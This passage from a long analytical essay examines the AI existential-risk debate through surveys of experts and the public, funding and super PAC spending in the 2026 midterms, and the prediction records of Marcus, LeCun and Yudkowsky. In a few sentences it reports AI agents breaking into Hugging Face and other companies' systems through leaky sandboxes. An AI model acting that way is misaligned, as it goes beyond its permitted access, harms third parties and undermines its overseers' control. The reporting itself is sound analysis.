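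Many of these skeptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. These skeptics disagree with safety advocates about the odds, but they take the risk seriously, unlike people who call the whole idea a hoax.

Leaders of the AI safety field give much higher estimates than the typical AI researcher. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5%, which was also the median answer among AI authors in 2023, and the highest was 95%. The question covered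 every cause, including nuclear war, so these figures slightly overstate how much the respondents fear AI.

### Where the line is drawn

Field mentions two computer scientists, LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. LeCun is in the minority among AI authors, most of whom gave at least 5%, but he would fit in among superforecasters. Yampolskiy is in the minority in all of these groups. An estimate of 10% is higher than most superforecasters' estimates but would have been among the lowest at the summit.

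The minority also changes with the size of the risk that counts as agreeing with the safety advocates.

| Group | Median | Minority if the line is 1% | Minority if the line is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | People above it | People above it |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | People below it | People above it |
| AI authors, 2023 | 5% | People below it | People above it |
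| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | People below it (there were none) | People above it |

At most a third of AI authors can have answered 50% or more to the first extinction question, since a larger share would have pushed the mean above 16.2%. So a skeptic can truthfully say that most experts don't expect AI to destroy humanity. If AI researchers would not ignore a 5% chance of extinction, a safety advocate can also truthfully say that most of them think the chance is too high to ignore. Each side tends to mention only the claim that supports its view.

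The definition of disaster matters as much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include less complete disasters. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10%. About half of AI authors had given at least 10% three years earlier, but the question they answered included disempowerment and mostly had no deadline. The researcher's view is therefore much more extreme, even though the number is the same.

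More recent panels have asked about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. But the study's examples of catastrophe included a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and its list of risks included unemployment and environmental harm. An AI ethics critic could easily agree with much of this and still consider extinction a distraction.

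The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports, the median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

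| Chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A scaling skeptic who expects slow progress and a safety advocate who expects rapid progress could therefore both accept the median expert's view of the danger. They would disagree about how fast AI will progress, and the record of past predictions is more useful for judging that than a count of experts on each side.

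The same panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. Superforecasters are the group least worried about extinction, but they don't seem to trust AI more than everyone else does.

### What the public thinks

The public sounds more alarmed than most experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought humans would probably lose control of it.

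The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, just after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More respondents wanted to pause AI development (48%) than continue it (31%). Trump voters also preferred a pause, though by a smaller margin than Harris voters. Accelerationists are therefore outnumbered among the American public, as Sacks complained. About half of Americans believed that AI leaders who give these warnings are sincere, and 26% called the warnings marketing, a result relevant to Ball and other skeptics who think the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction.

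These polls used words like "likely" and "moderate", which people interpret very differently. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its public panel for probabilities, the median chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%. Human extinction caused by AI would count as such an event, so a public that thought extinction more likely than not would probably have given a much higher number, although the YouGov question had no deadline and a different sample.

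People who fear extinction from AI aren't always pessimistic about its overall effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. Many of the experts in this majority also see a small chance of catastrophe.

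### People choose their field

Surveys of specialists have a selection problem. People who study AI risk may have entered the field because they already believed in the danger. Most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but it would be rash to conclude that studying religion reveals that God exists. People who build AI may be selected in the opposite direction, since someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to choose another career.

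An invented example shows how much career choice could skew opinion within each profession. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 students worry about AI. If 50 of the worried students and 9 of the others go into AI safety, 85% of the safety researchers will be worried. If 5 of the worried students and 180 of the others build AI, only 3% of the builders will be worried. The two professions would seem to have reached opposite conclusions, though nobody in either had learned anything new.

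Some samples have an obvious selection effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% from published AI researchers on nearly the same question. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the forecasters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The summit's 59 leaders worked on existential risk, and the results include only attendees who agreed to publication.

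Selection among the builders is harder to see, because no survey of AI authors can reach the people who stayed out of AI for fear of it. Fear doesn't always keep people out, since worry about AI risk led some to help found OpenAI and Anthropic. Field's results are compatible with selection on both sides. On the five-point scale, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But the sample included only 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

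This pattern would also appear if the safety researchers had learned more about the danger, or if people in industry knew more about what AI can do. Separating selection from learning would require asking students for their views before they choose a career and again years later, which none of these surveys did. The AI Impacts data offer a partial substitute, because respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought less. So an estimate of a few percent doesn't seem to be limited to converts, though an estimate of 25% may well be.

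Each side notices selection bias when it favors its opponents. A skeptic who dismisses safety researchers as self-selected should discount AI engineers for the same reason, and a safety advocate who says that engineers' livelihoods keep them from seeing the danger should also consider how people are chosen for safety summits. Published AI researchers as a whole are a better sample than either engineers or safety researchers, though they too chose to work on AI.

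### Whether the numbers are real beliefs

Another objection is that most AI researchers have no settled opinion about extinction and write down a number when asked. Dietterich doubts that most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis". A person who has never thought about the question may pick 5% because it sounds low without being dismissive.

The AI Impacts results contain some good evidence that respondents' forecasts are inconsistent. The median answer to the second extinction question, about losing control of AI, was twice the median for the first, even though the second covers only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster in the first and so can't be more probable. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116. An occupation is more or less a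 collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Grace mentions an even more extreme result from the institute's research. When people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that nobody has shown which answers are more reliable. She adds that a person who really means 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable for people who have a tiny number in mind, but it doesn't address those who have no number in mind.

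The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and it varied little between groups of researchers. The answer is stable across the profession, but individual researchers may not have thought about it, since a convenient number could be just as stable.

Some participants in other studies had clearly thought about the question. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics still gave about 0.1% after 80 hours of work, and the concerned group still gave 20% after 31 hours. Both groups held settled beliefs, though they can't both be accurate. More typical experts seem unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts on many AI questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

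The surveys are therefore more useful for testing claims about what experts think than for measuring the danger, and it makes little sense to argue over whether the 5% should be 4%. If about half of AI authors are willing to write down 10% or more for something like human extinction, it is false that no serious researcher takes the possibility seriously. The surveys also contradict the claim that AI researchers agree that catastrophe is likely. A skeptic who rejects the surveys because most researchers have no real opinion can't count those researchers as fellow skeptics.

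## Money and political power on each side

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work David Sacks cited, has tried to measure how much money the AI safety field has. The page *Test Information Space* reproduces a post in which she corrected two summaries that gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Both had left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. With that money included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By October 2026 her count had reached $2.879 billion.

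According to Fortune, the donors she named include Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A few large entries can make up much of a total like hers. The Future of Life Institute alone accounts for about 57% of the first corrected figure and 43% of the second.

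### What the totals include

Adding up the income of many charities can overstate how much they have spent. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a foundation, the foundation passes $60 million to smaller charities, and those charities spend $50 million by the end of the year. Their combined income is $160 million, but the donor gave only $100 million, and only $50 million of that has been spent on work.

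Pledges are even less reliable. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recounts that a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023 and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Anyone who had counted his future giving as money for AI safety would have been badly wrong.

The Bull Moose Project, a group critical of AI safety advocates, published a much larger estimate than Weiss-Blatt's. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's summary: a network of donors around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy called the Post's story deceptive. According to the same summary, about $611 million had gone to candidates, political groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organizations, which is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Moskovitz's foundation, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy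 to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, also funds work unrelated to AI, such as global health.

Future giving could be larger than anything so far. Pirate Wires (2026) expects well over $100 billion in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic to become available for philanthropy once the companies go public. These shares are for charitable causes in general, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. A skeptic can reasonably worry about this money, but it can't explain the influence the field already has.

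Even the $2.879 billion looks less dramatic as an annual figure. It would come to about $288 million a year if donors had spread it evenly over the ten years since Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Some of it paid for technical research, but The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the cost of the decade-long effort to persuade elite institutions at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some safety advocates describe their movement as poor, but that description is out of date.

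### Why investment in AI is a poor comparison

AI companies have far more money than AI safety charities, but most of it pays for chips, electricity and salaries, and they would spend it even if nobody had ever heard of AI existential risk. This spending isn't a campaign against concern about that risk, though it may give the companies a reason to run one.

Counting investment as advocacy also produces an absurd result for Anthropic. Its data center spending would count against AI safety, its donations to pro-regulation groups would count in favor, and the spending would always far exceed the donations.

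Investment does matter in other ways. It gives a company's owners a lot to lose from regulation, and a large employer can get a senator's attention without donating anything. But that is a measure of the industry's stake and its potential power, and potential power isn't the same as money spent on persuasion. A fairer comparison would match activities of the same kind, in the same country and over the same period:

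| What the money is for | AI safety field | AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Super PACs and gifts to candidates | Super PACs and gifts to candidates |
| Influence on officials | Fellowships, think tanks, lobbying | Lobbyists, trade associations, think tanks |
| Influence on the public | Videos, campaigns, journalism grants | Advertising and public relations on AI policy |
| Research on AI risk | Grants to charities and universities | Company safety teams |

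Much of the spending on each side is hard to measure. Companies report what they spend on federal lobbying, but for a large technology company that total covers taxes, privacy and trade as well as AI. Nonprofits on both sides can keep their donors secret. Build American AI, an industry-side nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending.

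Elections are the exception, because federal law makes super PACs report their income and spending. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them.

### Two networks of super PACs

The industry side moved first. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million network called Leading the Future. The network would support AI-friendly politicians from both parties, oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, and align with Sacks's views on regulation. It wanted one set of light national rules to replace state laws.

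Its opponents started a rival network, Public First, a few months later. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. WYSU (2026) reported that the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation had vast resources. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism, gave a similar reason for his own donations to candidates, telling Axios that politicians might be afraid to speak if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would go after them (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

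In early 2026 these donors could fairly say that the other side had more money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed counted a smaller amount in federal records, $75.1 million raised by the network's PACs as of June. Three gifts of $25 million, from Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife Anna, would make up nearly all of that. The $140 million may have included promised donations or money for the nonprofit.

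Transfers between groups can inflate these figures, as they can for charities. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the main PAC gave $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. Adding up the income of all three counts that $20 million twice.

Curi reported that Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted against it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the PAC received no new donations from July to September. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving.

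### Who outspent whom

By November 6, super PACs on the safety side had spent $44.4 million, about 61% of the combined total, and the industry's had spent $27.9 million, according to a tracker of federal filings cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The tracker run by Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, gives a slightly higher combined total of $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats.

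An accelerationist can therefore truthfully say that opponents outspent the industry in the 2026 elections, but it would be misleading to add that the industry was short of money. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. The group had chosen not to spend the money, perhaps because its support had become a liability. Sledge (2026) calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

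Not all of the $44.4 million came from people worried about extinction. Gage distinguishes the AI safety groups from those she calls AI populists, who object to who controls AI. The populists include Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead. An AI ethics critic would agree with much of what they say. According to Gage, the AI ethics camp has influence but spends nothing on elections, which supports its members' claim that they have less money than either of the other groups.

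All these amounts are small for American politics. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) counts $4.0 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races through November 13. White's $79 million would be about 2% of that.

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026), which also counted other PACs, put the safety side's total at $19 million.

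Bores lost to Micah Lasher, although the groups backing him spent about twice the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against him. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after the primary he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. Leading the Future's spending might still discourage politicians elsewhere from writing such laws.

### Reading the election results

Super PACs often advertise how often their candidates win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that this is misleading because a PAC can raise its success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 of the races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

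Leading the Future did badly by the stricter standard. It backed three Republicans in competitive general-election races, and all three lost. The most money went to South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her by about four points. Gage concludes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is slightly too harsh, because she also lists a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whose race Sataua includes among the most competitive.

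Supporters of regulation had better results, and some were spectacular. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of these targets were Republicans. The candidates Gage names for the two bigger networks suggest how much party mattered:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
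|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, apart from safe seats | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI dispute backed them. In Florida, Public First spent more than $850,000 supporting the Republican who lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported. With so few races, nobody can say how many votes either network's money changed.

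When an exit poll asked voters what had influenced them, 56% rated AI and data centers as crucial or a major factor. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. Their caution is more credible because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to claim a victory.

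The clearest vote on AI was on data centers, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can oppose a data center because of noise or higher electricity bills, so the results were a defeat for the industry but not an endorsement of the AI safety field.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The two sides overlap, with money from the AI industry supporting both. OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, while some OpenAI employees gave money to its opponents. Anthropic, itself an AI company, had given Public First Action $40 million by November. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Adding the $40 million to the super PACs' spending would therefore be a mistake, though such a gift can free up other donations for elections.

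Skeptics have a more serious complaint about the people who fund outside evaluations of AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million fundraising round in 2021 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings method and other projects, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

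A donor's investments could influence an evaluator even if the donor never interferes. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. If a harsh rating lowered the share price by 2%, the donor would lose $20 million, twice the annual grant. The evaluator's staff could work this out and might soften the rating without being asked.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) extends the charge to the whole field. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the companies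 is coming to depend on how much investors value them.

That is a reasonable concern about the future, but it is a weaker criticism of the Redwood investigation, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and the $36 million grant already existed. Berger's $40 billion figure is also a projection for all American charity, and only part of it would go to AI safety.

Defenders of the evaluators can also point to the evaluators' published work. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concedes that its evaluations are "not simply friendly". Donors who wanted to protect their shares could more easily have funded nobody. Some donors also fund campaigns for strict rules, which could lower the value of those shares. Few people without ties to the companies or their investors both understand these systems and want to pay for testing them.

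*Who Funds the Watchdogs* answers that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output", because medicine requires disclosure of such ties even when a study is critical. This is a good argument for disclosure, which would be easy for SaferAI, but it doesn't mean readers should ignore the ratings. They could check whether SaferAI is easier on Anthropic than on its competitors, since a low rating for OpenAI might even help someone who owns Anthropic shares. For the same reason, the three downgrades are reassuring only if some of them were for the company the funder has a stake in.

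### Who had access to office

Spending on elections is only one way to gain political power, and often not the cheapest. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, experts who work in government while a nonprofit pays them. By 2023 current and former fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees important in developing AI rules. The industry's super PACs spent about nine times as much on the 2026 elections and achieved much less.

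POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found that AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked for all three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to investigate AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told POLITICO that this network was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety. One critic called the money for such fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

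Those skeptics had a good case that they were the outsiders in Washington in 2023, at least on the question of which AI risks deserved attention. The safety side had fellows advising officials who were still learning about AI, though senators were free to ignore the advice. The skeptics' complaint was also specifically about fellowships, and counting only those would miss the AI companies' lobbyists.

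By 2025 accelerationists had replaced safety advocates as the insiders in the executive branch, where Sacks was AI czar. Safety advocates still had their donors and their contacts in Congress, but they had lost the office that mattered most for federal AI policy.

In July 2026, according to Pirate Wires, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. By August, Sacks was no longer AI czar. In September, President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and the Pentagon mocked effective altruism. That autumn, safety advocates had as little influence in the White House as ever, even though they were rich and much of the public agreed with them.

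Within weeks Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin report that at its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on "model control". It also assigned one official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Whether people can keep control of AI models is the AI safety field's central question, so the government was now studying a danger that Trump had just dismissed. The report may not lead to any rules, though, and officials can adopt an idea while still treating the people who promoted it as enemies.

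Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). That gives supporters of regulation a better chance from January 2027, but Leading the Future pointed out before the election that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it. At the end of 2026, accelerationists have better access to the White House, while safety advocates have better prospects in Congress. Most AI ethics critics are outsiders in a way that neither group is, because they have no super PAC or comparable donors.

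## Scaling skeptics and the record of predictions

Both sides cite a record of correct predictions more often than any other outside indicator. Checking such a record requires predictions with dates and clear meanings, and a count of the misses as well as the hits.

### Two dissenters from the AI industry

Gary Marcus is a psychologist and cognitive scientist who sold a machine learning company to Uber, according to Improve the News' *Gary Marcus*. He opposes the orthodoxy that large language models (LLMs) will become AGI if companies keep making them bigger. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (December 2025), he called the field's recent past "stagnant (all LLMs all the time)". He wants more work on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules.

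LeCun describes the same orthodoxy more rudely. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his remark that people who expect bigger LLMs to become superintelligent "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized". He argues that because AI companies hire each other's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, none of them can risk trying anything different. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs "complete BS".

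Scaling skeptics disagree about whether they are still outsiders. Marcus wrote in December that faith in scaling had faded and that few people would still publicly dispute his view that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. Six months later, LeCun was still describing a monoculture.

LeCun probably lost some influence at Meta because of his dissent. He had been the founding director of its AI research lab and then its chief AI scientist. Fortune (2025) reported that he left after twelve years, as the company moved toward more powerful LLMs under a new AI chief, Alexandr Wang. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he says many people at Meta would have liked him to keep his opinion of LLMs to himself. But he wasn't silenced, and investors backed his new company, which planned a partnership with Meta.

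Marcus has mostly had to put up with ridicule. When Casey Newton criticized AI skeptics in 2024, Marcus replied with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, which opens with a joke from *Annie Hall* about being reduced to a stereotype. He has also had a large audience. His newsletter has thousands of paid subscribers, according to Reletter's *Marcus on AI*, and he has testified before the US Senate.

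Marcus and LeCun draw different conclusions about risk. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that his first choice for an AI law was "preflight checks", similar to the government's review of new drugs. Later that year he said he worried about "catastrophic risk rather than existential risk". LeCun rejects extinction risk and opposes slowing AI down.

Marcus and LeCun agree about the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, calls "rogue AI" "really just bad software". LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked, and that the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Marcus thinks the owners of such software could be liable for serious harm. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building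 jet aircraft. That comparison fits Marcus's view better, because governments require a new jet to pass many tests before airlines can fly it.

LeCun also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Many other skeptics believe AI companies give this warning because it is good marketing.

### Marcus's predictions

Marcus makes more dated predictions than most people in this dispute, which is to his credit.

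| Prediction | Made in | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling would run out | 2022 | Wrong so far about AI progress, arguable about scaling alone |
| No lasting lead for OpenAI, price wars, elusive profits | 2023 | Mostly right |
| Methods that can check their own answers would help mathematics more than other fields | 2024 | Right so far |
| People would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | 2025 | Doubtful |
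| AI would be an issue in the 2026 midterms | 2025 | Right |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | 2025 | Open |

Marcus made the financial predictions in August 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, and claims them as a success in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). Most have held up, but they concern the AI business, and a company can lose money on a product that works very well, especially if its competitors have one too.

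The bubble prediction is harder to score. Marcus recalls that in May 2026 people were talking about stock-market values of $1 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which suggests that the market hadn't peaked in 2025. But he had added that valuations might rise before they fell, so hardly any price in 2026 could have proved him wrong.

Marcus's 2022 warning that scaling would "run out" matters most. If it meant that AI would soon stop improving much, it was wrong. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If it meant only that companies would need something besides more data and computing power, Marcus has a better case, because they also began training models to reason step by step and check their work. A critical post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, answers that these reasoning models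 are still LLMs with extra training. Both descriptions are accurate. But the warning sounds like the first meaning, and the second is easier for Marcus to defend.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest case for scaling skeptics came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the proof was correct.

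In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls someone asking at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away. In the title, he makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 term for language models that implies they only repeat patterns in text.

The proof was also one of many. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list an 80-year-old Paul Erdős conjecture that AI disproved in May, a famous fluid-flow problem it solved in September, and hundreds of other solutions in October. They object that proofs should give people insight and that AI's have not. This lack of insight is a loss for mathematicians, but it is little evidence of how capable AI is. A machine that could solve any problem without explaining itself would, if anything, be harder to control.

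Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He gave three main reasons:

- Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the AI for months.
- The work relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar.
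- A computer can verify a proof, but most real problems have no such check.

He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and turned out to be useful for little else.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The chess comparison is also strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. Marcus's point about verification is much better, and he had made it two years earlier. He also counts Lean as symbolic AI, so he can present the proof as a success for the hybrid systems he recommends. This is fair, but few readers of his 2022 warning about scaling would have thought it allowed for an LLM helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis four years later.

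### Who keeps the score

Marcus says that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true, and he had earlier claimed seven out of seven for 2024. He graded both lists himself, and people tend to grade themselves generously. One critic tested the 2024 list by inverting each prediction and asking which version fit the facts better. This works well for "7-10 GPT-4 level models", since anyone can count the models, but not for "modest lasting corporate adoption", because nobody said how much adoption would be more than modest.

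A larger check, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used two AI models to judge 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. The analysis is useful because it includes claims he might not bring up himself, but a simple count gives a remark about one chatbot's mistakes as much weight as a forecast about the whole field. It also stopped in March 2026, before the year's most impressive proofs.

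Other skeptics have done worse. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* begins with Zitron's claim in 2024 that Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying. All three are still in business. Unlike most people who grade the other side's predictions, Luu discloses his own investments and a failed interview at an AI company so that readers can judge whether he has a motive.

### LeCun's predictions

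LeCun made his most famous failed prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within two years, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His prediction that they would not learn this fact was wrong, even if, as he can reply, they still don't understand tables.

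Most of his other claims are still open. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* records his 2023 statement that human-level AI was decades away, which nobody can confirm before the 2040s. His claim that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs has no date, so an LLM reaching that level would prove it wrong, but the passage of time could never prove it right.

In October 2026 he also said that AI only replays human knowledge except in mathematics and software, so the Riemann proof a month later didn't contradict him. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. If AI systems are already original in those fields, they may be able to help design better AI systems, and the argument for AI risk starts from that possibility.

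### Garfinkel's audit of Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky also has a long record, and the best-known critique of it came from someone who takes AI risk seriously. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* because he thought too many people were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. He collected examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions:

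- In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought human extinction would follow by default.
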